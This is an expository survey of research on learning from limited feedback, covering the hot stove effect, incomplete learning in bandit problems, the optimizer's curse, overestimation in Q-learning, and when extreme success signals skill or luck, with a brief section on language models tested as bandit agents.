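In some gambles, the hot stove effect and reliance on small samples predict opposite choices. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) tested one such gamble. At a university in Kyoto, 42 students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. Most small samples make the risky button look better, because it usually pays more. The hot stove effect favours the safe button, because a zero discourages people from trying the risky one again.

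The students pressed the risky button 48% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev with the same payoffs, the figure was 63%, which suggested that reliance on small samples was the stronger tendency. Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies were about equally important and roughly cancelled each other out.

In another problem, the risky button gave 32 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its average was again 3.2 points, but both tendencies now favoured the safe 3 points, because most small samples of the risky button contained only zeros. Students pressed the risky button 22% of the time, compared with 28% in the earlier experiment.

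Individual results in the first problem varied widely. Five students chose the risky button more than 90% of the time, and eight chose it less than 5% of the time. Three of those eight pressed it exactly once in 400 rounds, which fits the hot stove effect if they had drawn a zero. But two never pressed it, so a bad result can't have put them off. They may have seen no reason to experiment, because always choosing the safe button cost them only about 80 points on average, or 24 yen.

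Ordinary risk aversion would also favour the safe button in both problems, and Fujikawa had no group with full feedback to rule it out. Differences between the participants could also explain why the results differed from those of the earlier experiment. However, Fujikawa notes that people neglect rare outcomes most clearly in experiments that control the hot stove effect, for example by showing both payoffs. This is consistent with the hot stove effect partly offsetting that neglect when people see only one payoff.

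### Executives who have seen a firm in trouble

In *Looking in the Rearview Mirror*, Dittmar and Duchin (2016) traced the careers of more than 9,000 managers to see whether working for a firm in financial distress affected how they later ran other firms. Firms whose chief executives had worked for a distressed firm borrowed less, held more cash and invested less.

According to a digest by Goyal (2016), about 24% of the chief executives had such an experience. Their firms had 7–13% less debt, 5–12% more cash and 5–10% less capital spending than firms run by other chief executives. Good experiences had hardly any effect on policy. Goyal also mentions a suggestion that this caution reduces firms' value because they pass up profitable investments.

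Cautious firms may prefer to hire cautious managers, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. To reduce this problem, Dittmar and Duchin studied changes of chief executive that were not caused by the firm's policies, and looked at experience managers had gained in more junior roles at other firms. They also found stronger effects in poorly governed firms, where chief executives presumably face less resistance when they act on their personal beliefs.

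Later studies found similar patterns elsewhere. In *Hot-Stove Effects* (2021), Faulkner and García-Feijóo report that chief executives who had experienced distress were less likely to pay or increase dividends. In *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* (2024), Cole, Garcia-Feijoo and Hernandez followed 658 heads of American commercial banks from 1992 to 2022. At the average bank, a chief executive's earlier experience of distress was associated with a liquidity ratio about 20% higher, a main capital ratio about 7% higher and leverage only 1% lower. Good experiences again had no effect.

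The weak effect of good experiences fits the hot stove effect, but these studies can't show that it is the cause, because none of them compares managers who saw the results of bolder policies with managers who did not. Distress may have made the managers dislike risk more, or taught them something true about its dangers. Dittmar and Duchin, and Cole and colleagues, also found that recent experiences matter more than distant ones. A bad impression should not fade if managers never test it, so they probably forget or also learn from other firms.

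Researchers have usually attributed the link between firms' past performance and their risk-taking to changing attitudes to risk. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational Risk Taking*, offers a simpler explanation, that organizations merely avoid activities that have gone badly.

### Online ratings

A group can show the hot stove effect even if each member tries an option only once. Suppose two equally good restaurants each deserve an average of 4 stars. The first two customers at one restaurant give it an average of 3 stars, and the first two at the other give it an average of 5. The lower-rated restaurant then attracts two more customers and the higher-rated one attracts eighteen, with both groups giving 4 stars on average. The restaurants end up with ratings of 3.5 and 4.1. The mean of these two ratings is 3.8, which is too low, although the 24 individual scores average 4.

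In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2018), Le Mens and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 80 million online ratings. They found that items with high average ratings tend to attract more new ratings than those with low averages. In their computer simulations, this difference created a negative bias in the averages. According to an abstract for a seminar on the same research, the bias is particularly strong for items with few ratings.

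The field data show that customers give more ratings to items that already look good, but estimates of the resulting error depend on the simulations, because nobody knows an item's true quality. Real ratings can also be too high, since people tend to buy what they expect to like. A shopper should still be more careful about dismissing a product with a poor average from five reviews than one with the same average from five hundred.

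## How a learner settles on an inferior option for good

An agent that underrates the best available option may keep choosing an inferior one indefinitely, because it stops gathering the evidence that would correct its estimate. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

The standard example has two options that each give 1 or 0. The better one gives 1 60% of the time and the worse one 50%. The agent tries each once and then follows the greedy rule, choosing the option with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the better option gives 0 on its first try and the worse one gives 1. The agent then chooses the worse option every time. Later failures lower that option's average, but it stays above 0 because it includes a success, while the better option's average stays at 0 because the agent never tries it again.

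The full risk of settling on the worse option is higher than 20%. Both first trials fail in another 20% of cases, leaving the estimates tied at 0. If the agent breaks ties at random, it keeps choosing at random until one option succeeds, then stays with that option forever. The first success comes from the worse option with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), or 45%, which adds 9 percentage points. Some agents whose first trials both succeed also end up with the worse option. At least 29% of agents therefore get stuck, and each of them loses 0.1 per round on average, so expected regret grows in proportion to time.

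The table of outcomes drawn in advance, described earlier, helps predict which option the greedy agent settles on. Each column has a running average, recalculated after every cell. Apart from ties, the agent settles on the option whose running average has the higher minimum. Once the other option's average falls below that minimum, the agent has no reason to return to it. A single bad stretch can therefore eliminate the best option, and an early stretch is the most dangerous because each outcome then has the most weight in the average.

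### More data, optimism and pessimism

In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues studied how this risk changes when the agent starts with more data. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. No customer experiments for the benefit of later ones, so if they all trust the average ratings, as a group they follow the greedy rule.

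Suppose each of two products starts with ten reviews. Buyers can settle on the worse product for good if the better one's average starts slightly lower and the worse one's average never falls to that level. This doesn't require all ten reviews of the better product to be bad, which happens only about once in 10,000 cases. Banihashem and colleagues proved that if the products are close in quality, the probability of settling on the worse one is at least of the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of initial reviews of each. Collecting a hundred times as many initial reviews therefore reduces this minimum probability only by a factor of ten.

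Initial data give much better protection when the options differ greatly in quality. The bound then also includes a factor that falls exponentially with N × difference². For products that satisfy 60% and 50% of customers, N × difference² reaches 1 when each has a hundred reviews. The bounds leave some constants unspecified, so they show how the risk changes with N but not its exact size.

Customers may also be more hopeful or more cautious than the averages justify. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer rate a product anywhere within

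average ± √(η/n)

where n is the product's number of reviews and η sets how far customers may depart from the average. If every customer takes the top of this range, the neglected product gets the larger bonus, so customers try it more often. The risk of failure then falls exponentially as η rises, but it doesn't reach zero. To keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of customers, η has to grow with the logarithm of that number, as it does in UCB1.

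Pessimistic customers, who judge each product by the bottom of its range, lower their estimate of the neglected product most, and the minimum risk is about the same as for neutral customers. Optimists, by contrast, occasionally try the neglected product, and all later customers see the result. Even if only a small share of customers are optimistic, the long-run risk is nearly as low as if all of them were, although the group takes longer to correct its mistakes.

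Customers might also explore for their own benefit if each makes several choices. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* considers customers who each make a fixed number of choices and pay a small cost for every trial. It proves that the group can still abandon the better of two options, even though the customers' exploration could in principle add up. This holds whether customers care about their total, best or worst outcome. Each customer has only a few choices in which to use a discovery, so an option with a poor enough record isn't worth trying. The next customer starts with the same record and equally few choices, so the option remains untried.

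### Decoys

In these examples, results from one option provide no evidence about the other. The greedy rule does better when they do. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo work out exactly when such evidence keeps a greedy agent from settling on an inferior option for good in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*.

The agent has a finite list of possible worlds, which includes the real one. Each world specifies the average outcome of every option. In each round, the agent uses least squares to find the world that best fits the outcomes so far, then chooses the option that is best in that world.

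An inferior option is *self-identifiable* if knowing its true average would be enough to conclude that it is inferior. A *decoy* is a false world in which an inferior option has its true average but is the best option. If the agent believes the decoy and acts on it, the results will match its expectations.

If the true averages are 0.6 and 0.5, a world with averages of 0.4 and 0.5 is a decoy, because an agent that believes in it chooses the second option and gets the 50% success rate it expects. An agent that knows the two averages add up to 1.1 can rule out this decoy and any other, because a second average of 0.5 implies a first average of 0.6. This is why the greedy rule succeeds when the total is known, as mentioned earlier.

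Slivkins, Xu and Zuo prove that the greedy rule succeeds exactly when there is no decoy, or equivalently when every inferior option is self-identifiable. Success means that regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data the agent starts with. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each option, it has a positive probability of choosing the same inferior option in every later round.

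The rule succeeds when there is no decoy. Once the agent has chosen an inferior option many times, the option's observed average is very likely to be close to its true one. Any world with a different value for that option then fits the data worse than the real world does, so the best-fitting world must have the correct value. Without a decoy, the option is not the best one in any world with that value, so the agent chooses something else. The expected number of times the agent chooses inferior options therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

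If there is a decoy, two chance events are together enough to trap the agent. One is that the first trial of every option except the best one in the decoy world gives a result close to that option's average in that world. The other is that the average result of the decoy world's best option stays close to its true value in all later rounds. These events are independent because they depend on different outcomes, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur. When they do, the decoy always fits the data best and the agent always acts on it.

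The proof guarantees a probability of permanent failure that can be extremely small, especially with many options, so the theorem shows where such failure is possible, but not that it is common. However, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo find that decoys themselves are common. They occur in almost all problems of several standard types, including those in which the agent knows only that similar options have similar averages. In such a problem, an inferior option would be the best one in a world where it kept its true average and the other options had lower averages the less they resembled it. That world is consistent with what the agent knows about similarity.

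### When the greedy rule works

Problems without decoys are easy for almost any method. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo show that an agent will also succeed on these problems with any rule that avoids an option once the data clearly identify it as inferior. For example, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied the case in which every option's average is a linear function of the same unknown number. Any option's results then help to estimate the averages of all the others, and the greedy agent eventually settles on the best option.

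Variety in the situations the agent faces can also replace exploration. Suppose a news site describes each possible pairing of a headline and a visitor by a few numerical features, and the chance of a click is a weighted sum of these features. The site doesn't know the weights, but they are the same for all headlines. If the features vary enough from visitor to visitor, the site will see enough combinations to work out every weight, even if it always shows the headline it expects to do best. Bastani and colleagues (2021), among others, proved that the greedy rule does well under such conditions. Small random variations in the features are enough, although less variation means slower learning.

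This works only if the variation covers every relevant feature. If only one headline comes with a video, and the site wrongly estimates that videos put visitors off, it may never show that headline, and data on the other headlines can't correct the mistake. This also requires the weighted sum. If the site can assume only that similar visitors respond similarly to similar headlines, it can't draw conclusions about pairings far from those it has tried, and decoys are common again.

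A greedy agent can also do well when there are very many good options. Jedor and colleagues (2021), among others, proved that its regret per round can shrink to zero in such cases. In one example, the options' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are many more options than the square root of the number of rounds (far more than 100 options for 10,000 rounds). Early bad results will still eliminate many good options, but some of those close to the best will avoid such a run, and the agent can settle on one of them and lose little reward.

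### Why a rational agent can stop too soon

Unlike a greedy agent, an agent can take full account of the value of information, but it may still fall into these traps. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller chooses from a finite set of prices to maximize expected profit over an unlimited future, with later profits counting for less. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), which studies the same problem, summarizes Rothschild's finding that even a seller who follows the best possible policy isn't certain to learn the truth.

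Suppose the manager choosing between suppliers knows that A is on time in 70% of weeks, while B's rate is either 90% or 50%. The manager thinks there is a probability p that B's rate is 90%, and values each week's deliveries at 90% of the previous week's. Ordering from B this week has an expected shortfall of 0.2 − 0.4p compared with A. If B is the better supplier, switching to it would gain 0.2 in every later week, worth 1.8 today. The information from this week's order therefore can't be worth more than 1.8p, even if that one order revealed B's rate. Once p is below 9%, the shortfall is larger than 1.8p, and the manager should stop trying B.

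If p starts at 50%, one late delivery lowers it to 17% and a second to 4%. A good B has a 1% chance of being late on its first two deliveries, and a manager who acts rationally will then have given up on it for good. A more patient manager, who values each week at 99% of the one before, may keep trying B for longer, but by the same reasoning should stop at the latest when p falls below about 1%. Three late deliveries in a row are enough for that, and a good B has a 0.1% chance of starting with three, so patience makes the mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Other unlucky sequences add to both the 1% and the 0.1%.

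Denrell's optimal learners, described earlier, gave up one good risky option in nine for the same reason. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed more generally that discounting the future leads to incomplete learning, even under the optimal strategy, in a broad class of bandit problems where trying one option gives no information about the others. Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied more general problems in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* and proved that beliefs settle down under general conditions, but not always on the truth. In some cases, complete learning is optimal.

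A seller can also stop learning while still making sales, if the price is uninformative. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The two demand curves cross at a price of 1, where half of customers buy in either case. If the seller believes with probability 2/3 that the second curve is correct, a price of 1 maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. Whether or not that customer buys, the seller's belief stays at 2/3, so the seller charges 1 again. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses 8% or 6% of the achievable revenue, respectively.

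This seller considers only the next customer. Harrison and colleagues show that such a seller's prices can drift towards the uninformative price from other starting points too. They also cite a 1984 paper in which McLennan showed that the same can happen to a seller who plans ahead optimally but discounts the future.

### Learning the effect of one's own actions

The same problem can arise with more than two possible demand curves and without dropping an option completely. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that being free to adjust an action by any amount, and continuing to adjust it as beliefs change, is usually not enough to prevent this, even though an agent that does so would seem to experiment all the time.

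Consider a firm that chooses an advertising level x in every period and sees its sales:

sales = α + βx + noise

The firm doesn't know its baseline sales α or the effect of advertising β, but it knows the form of the equation and updates its beliefs correctly. Advertising at level x costs x²/2, so the best level is x = β. Suppose α and β are both 1, but the firm believes that α is 1.25 and β is 0.5. It chooses x = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Actual sales average 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which matches the forecast, but the firm earns an average of 1.375 per period when it could earn 1.5. Economists call such a self-confirming pair of belief and action a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*.

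Unlike an agent with a fixed wrong assumption, this firm is willing to revise both numbers. To tell them apart, however, it must vary its advertising. If V is the precision of its belief about β, meaning 1 divided by the variance, each period raises V by roughly

(current x − average of past x)²

Repeating the average level teaches the firm nothing about β.

Random changes in sales do alter the firm's estimate of β and therefore its advertising. But the estimate moves in proportion to the gap between the current level and the past average. For a firm that maximizes only this period's expected profit, the gap changes roughly as follows once it has a long record:

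new gap = old gap × (1 + surprise in sales / V)

The surprises average about zero, but repeated multiplication shrinks the gap. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. As the gap shrinks, each period adds less information, and V stops growing before the firm has learned β.

Kaji and colleagues prove that, for almost all true values of α and β that meet the proof's conditions, the estimate of β settles on a wrong number with probability one. This holds for a wide range of rules in which the action responds smoothly to beliefs, including rules of thumb and automated systems that maximize each period's payoff. Rules that always aim for the same predicted outcome are an exception, and complete learning can be likely under them.

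The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), extends the result to agents that plan ahead and experiment optimally. A rough calculation for the advertising firm shows why planning ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the firm has settled on one level of advertising and considers departing from it by d for one period:

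- The departure costs d²/2 in this period's profit.
- Uncertainty about β costs the firm 1/(2V) per period on average. The experiment raises V by about d², which reduces this cost by about d²/(2V²) in every later period.
- If the firm values each period at δ times the one before, these savings are worth δ/(1 − δ) × d²/(2V²) today.

The savings exceed the cost only if V is below √(δ/(1 − δ)). Because d² appears on both sides, making the experiment smaller doesn't help. For δ = 0.9, the limit is V = 3, so experiments stop being worthwhile when the firm's belief about β still has a standard deviation of 0.58. For δ = 0.99, the limit is about 10, and the standard deviation is 0.32. The remaining changes in advertising come almost entirely from the firm revising its beliefs, and those die out as before.

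The full proof covers plans of experiments and many kinds of payoff, including monopoly pricing and a central bank's control of inflation. Kaji and colleagues show that near a concentrated belief, an optimal agent's actions stay so close to a smooth rule that the earlier result applies. For every δ below 1 and almost all true values that satisfy their conditions, the agent ends up with a wrong slope. The firm in the advertising case could work this out in advance and would still follow the same policy.

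They also simulated the advertising firm for 1,000 periods with δ = 0.6 and a true effect of 1. Firms that started with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 finished with a median estimate of 0.53. Firms that started at 1.5 with the same standard deviation finished with a median of 1.36. The first group gave too much credit to their baseline sales and too little to advertising, which resembles overconfidence, while the second group made the opposite mistake.

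The theorem doesn't specify how large the final error will be, and an agent may end up close to the truth. The error is also consistent with good planning, since by the agent's own standard further experiments would lose more than they would gain. However, Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that some policy arbitrarily close to optimal always learns everything that the agent's actions could reveal. Other policies just as close to optimal can have very different long-run results. Kaji and colleagues also note that outside data, compulsory experiments or naturally occurring variation could restore learning.

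The conclusion changes if the agent doesn't discount the future. An agent that cares only about its long-run average payoff can experiment forever, as long as it does so rarely enough that the average loss per period shrinks to zero. It can then learn completely and still achieve the best possible average payoff. Bandit theorists usually judge methods by long-run regret, which corresponds to this case. A method that does very well by this standard can therefore explore too much for any agent that discounts the future, however slightly.

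### Language models as bandit agents

Researchers have also tested whether language models explore. They describe the options and earlier outcomes in a prompt and ask the model what to choose next. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it learns about the options must come from the prompt.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model abandons the best option. A *suffix failure* occurs at a given round if the model never chooses the best option from that round to the end of the test. In a finite test, this is the closest equivalent to permanently settling on an inferior option.

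Instructions can affect how a model approaches a task. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that stated only a general goal with prompts that told the model to explore. Models given only a general goal often committed early to an inferior option. They apparently did not infer from the task that they needed to explore.

Training on bandit problems can improve a model's score while making permanent mistakes more common. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), researchers trained language models this way and tested them over 300 rounds. The trained models had lower regret than the original model but more suffix failures, in which a model never chooses the best option again after some round, because they stopped exploring sooner. Early commitment avoids the reward lost to exploration in every test and does serious damage only when the model commits to the wrong option, so average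 regret can be low even if the model never recovers in some tests.

These experiments used GPT-4 and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They show that language models can fail as a greedy agent does, but are a poor guide to how often current models do.

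## Why the best-looking option is overrated

Suppose the manager has ten possible suppliers instead of two and places five trial orders with each. All ten are on time in 70% of weeks. There is still an 84% chance that at least one delivers all five orders on time. The manager will then choose a supplier with a perfect record and expect nearly perfect service, but the supplier will be on time in only 70% of weeks.

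The manager ordered equally often from every supplier, so each record is an unbiased estimate. The error comes from choosing the supplier with the best record, because that supplier probably had good luck.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. Harrison and March had already written about such "postdecision surprises" in 1984. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016) cites them for the related point that extreme performance usually involves extreme luck, which is unlikely to last.

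The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. The truly best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and no option has a higher true value. On average, therefore, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its own true value. The two averages are equal only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate.

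In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. It is also proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so four times as many observations of each option would halve it.

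The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more, because luck then has less influence on which one comes first. The following figures are for three options with equally spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The 2006 paper gave much lower figures for the disappointment, such as 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. The lower figures match the difference between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option. But an agent that has chosen a worse option gets that option's value, so its disappointment is larger.

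A supplier that disappoints may still have been the right choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the manager knows nothing else about the suppliers, the one with the best record is still the best guess. The harm comes from relying on the estimate itself, for example by promising customers delivery dates that assume a perfect supplier. Smith and Winkler also suggest that the curse may make decision makers distrust analysts. A company that reviews only the projects it approved will find that the forecasts for them were too optimistic, even if the forecasts for all proposed projects were right on average.

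### Underrated options and an overrated leader

The hot stove effect makes the estimate of each option too low on average, whereas the optimizer's curse makes the highest estimate too high. Both biases can occur in the same agent's data. In the earlier example, two options that each succeed half the time get one draw each, and the better-looking one gets a third draw. Each option's average is then 0.0625 too low in expectation.

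The average of whichever option leads at the end depends on the first two draws. If both succeeded, the leader finishes with an average of 1. If only one did, the leader's final average is 0.75 in expectation, and if neither did, it is 0.25. Since exactly one success is twice as likely as either of the other cases, the expected value is

(1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.6875

The leader is therefore overrated by 0.1875. The other option's expected average is 0.1875, so it is underrated by 0.3125. An option picked in advance is equally likely to be the leader or the other, so its expected bias is the mean of +0.1875 and −0.3125, which is the −0.0625 found earlier.

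Before the third draw, the leader was overrated by 0.25 and the other option was underrated by the same amount. The third draw partly corrects the leader's rating, but it never goes to an option that failed while its rival succeeded, so that option's rating remains too low.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Shin and colleagues worked out a general rule for the direction of the error. The rule depends on what happens when one outcome of an option is higher and the rest of their table of outcomes, drawn in advance, stays the same.

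| Decision that depends on the outcomes | Effect of a higher outcome | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| How often to try each option | The agent tries the option at least as often | Too low |
| When to stop collecting data | The agent stops no later | Too high |
| Which option to report or adopt | The agent is at least as likely to pick that option | Too high |

Each row assumes that the other two decisions don't depend on the outcomes. When several do, the result depends on a single quantity for each option:

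- 1 / (number of trials), if the agent picks the option at the end
- 0, if it does not

The direction of the bias depends on a quantity that equals one divided by an option's number of trials if that option is picked, and zero otherwise. If a higher outcome from the option can raise this quantity but never lower it, the option's average is too high in expectation when it is picked. If a higher outcome can lower the quantity but never raise it, the average is too low. Running extra trials after good results makes the quantity smaller, while stopping early after good results or picking an option because it did well makes it larger.

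Stopping a comparison early can exaggerate the difference between two options by biasing the estimates for both. Suppose an analyst alternates between two versions of a web page and stops as soon as the new version is far enough ahead. The new version's average is then too high in expectation and the old version's is too low, even though the analyst tried both equally often.

Shin and colleagues also studied lil'UCB, a UCB rule for finding the best of several options, in which all three decisions depend on the outcomes. It stops once one option has received a large enough share of the trials, and reports that option. They proved that the reported option's average is too high in expectation, whatever the number of options. In their simulations, the error was larger when the options differed more, because lil'UCB stops sooner when the best option is obvious and so has fewer trials to average.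 Smith and Winkler's example shows the opposite pattern because the precision of its estimates is fixed.

### How an overestimate spreads

In many tasks, the value of an action depends partly on what the agent can do next. *Q-learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate for every action in every situation. After each action, it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

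where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The highest estimate tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, and the formula makes this error part of the estimate for the previous action. That estimate may in turn be the highest in its own situation and raise the estimates of still earlier actions.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the effect can be. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, the average overestimate is 0.2.

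Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, γ is 0.9, and the highest estimate is too high by 0.2 each time the robot uses it:

| Action | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Last step to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| One step earlier | 0.90 | 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08 |
| Two steps earlier | 0.81 | 0.9 × (1.08 + 0.2) = 1.15 |
| Three steps earlier | 0.73 | 0.9 × (1.15 + 0.2) = 1.22 |

The true values rise as the robot gets closer to the goal, so acting on them would lead it there. The estimates fall instead, which gives the robot a reason to stay away. This reversal occurs whenever γ is above 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. This calculation is a worst case because it assumes the same overestimate at every step.

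Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction with a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle on the way to a goal. With the learning method that worked best overall, the robot failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One neural network's estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

The errors in these tests came from *function approximation*. When there are too many situations to list, an agent uses a neural network or another formula to estimate values in new situations from values in similar ones. The agent then needs much less experience, but a lucky result for one action can also raise the estimates of similar actions. A network of limited size may keep some of these errors no matter how much data it gets.

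Random rewards can cause overestimation even when the agent stores every estimate separately. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option of walking away, which pays nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updating the estimates for all the bets, the estimated value of each bet was between $22.63 and $22.67.

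The overestimate lasted because every bet led back to the same table. With γ at 0.95, a lucky win on one number raised the highest estimate, and 95% of that estimate then counted towards the value of every bet. Van Hasselt's program gave the nth update a weight of 1/n, which makes an error shared by all the bets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.05. More than half the error therefore remains after 100,000 updates, even if no new errors occur. Weights that fell more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60.

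The program's main mistake was to rank every bet above walking away. Its ranking of the bets themselves mattered less, because their estimates differed by only a few cents. Q-learning would eventually correct the mistake, since van Hasselt notes that the estimates converge to the true values under standard conditions, which include trying every action without limit. But the roulette example shows that the correction can come too late to be useful. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement-learning algorithms.

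### Top performers who are not the most able

In the simplest examples of the optimizer's curse, the top-ranked option is worse than it looks but still the best guess. In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that it isn't always the best guess, because the most successful people in a group can be less able on average than those just below them.

The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, describes a simulation in which five million players each played 50 rounds. A win or loss in one round made the same result more likely in the next. Players differed in skill and in how strongly each result influenced the next. The most skilled players tended to have about 40 wins, and average skill fell as the number of wins rose further.

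A simplified version shows why. Suppose a player's skill is the chance of winning the first round, and skills are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Half of the players have that same chance in every round, independent of earlier results. For the other half, the first result repeats in all later rounds. In this second group, half of the players win all 50 rounds, compared with 2% in the first group. About 96% of perfect scores therefore come from a repeated first win, and the average skill behind a perfect score is 68%. Players with exactly 40 wins must belong to the first group, and their average skill is higher, at 79%.

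Only a perfect score is suspicious in this version, and players with 49 wins are more skilled than those with 40. In Denrell and Liu's simulation, the influence of earlier results varied in degree, so average skill began to fall well before the highest score.

Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts in the American pop charts from 1980 to 2008. After acts reached the top 20, their next single peaked between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single.

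Ordinary regression to the mean would bring the top acts closer to the rest but would not put them behind. Chart position depends on publicity and on how well listeners remember the previous hit, as well as on talent. Those advantages should help the acts that have just had the biggest hits, so the reversal is harder to explain without unusual luck. The data can't rule out other causes, such as a novelty song whose follow-up doesn't interest listeners.

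### When extreme success is a good sign

How much an extreme result reveals depends on the kind of luck involved. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, considered firms whose performance is the sum of skill and luck. Half have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0. In one version, luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In another, it follows a long-tailed distribution (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), in which enormous values are much more common. The probability that a firm is highly skilled, given its performance, is then:

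| Performance | Normal luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | just over 50% |

A low-skilled firm needs luck of 10 to reach a performance of 10, while a highly skilled one needs only 9. Under the normal distribution, luck of 9 is thousands of times as likely as luck of 10, so the result is strong evidence of skill. Under the long-tailed distribution, the two are almost equally likely, so the result is weak evidence of skill.

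A program that generates many answers and keeps the one that an automatic scorer rates highest has the same problem. Suppose the quality of the answers and the scorer's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring answer of 100 then scores about 3.5 above average, half from real quality and half from error. Generating more answers would raise both halves. But if the scorer's errors are long-tailed, perhaps because it badly misjudges a few strange answers, the top score in a very large batch will be almost entirely error. The chosen answer may then be hardly better than a random one.

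It also matters whether luck lasts. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing 10% with new ones in every period. When each firm kept the same long-tailed luck for life, the share of highly skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards 50%, because the firms that survived longest were mostly those with enormous luck. When each firm's luck changed at random in every period, the share kept rising. A long record of success is therefore good evidence of skill if luck changes from period to period, but not if a single stroke of luck could have produced the whole record.

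If success makes further success easier, a person who succeeds after a failure may be more impressive than one who succeeds twice. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example with equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality people. In the first period, 60% of high-quality people and 40% of low-quality people succeed. After a success, their chances of succeeding again are 70% and 59.5%, so a second success is weak evidence of quality. After a failure, their chances are 50% and 5%. Someone who succeeds twice is therefore 64% likely to be of high quality, while someone who fails and then succeeds is 87% likely to be. If low-quality people instead succeed 20% of the time after a failure, the 87% falls to 63% and the advantage disappears.

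Denrell, Liu and Maslach found that, among Canadian ice hockey players in the top North American league, those whom the junior league had initially passed over scored more points and earned more than those it had selected. They found a similar pattern in the Music Lab experiment, in which separate groups of participants chose among the same 48 songs. Among songs that reached the same final market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality. Early failure may have motivated the hockey players to train harder, but it can't have improved the songs.

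Luck also matters more when earlier selection has left competitors similar in skill. If skill and luck both have a variance of 1, about half of a performer's lead over the average reflects skill. If selection reduces the variance of skill to 0.25, only a fifth does. Liu and Tsay describe a 1977 study by March and a co-author in which the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents looked almost random. The study's explanation was that superintendents who had risen so far were all similarly skilled, not that they lacked skill.

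### Copying the winner

People find it hard to discount extreme success. In an experiment by Denrell and Liu, observers received clear feedback and had an incentive to judge performers accurately. Even so, 58% assumed that the most successful performers were the most skilled when they were not, according to a University of Warwick press release.

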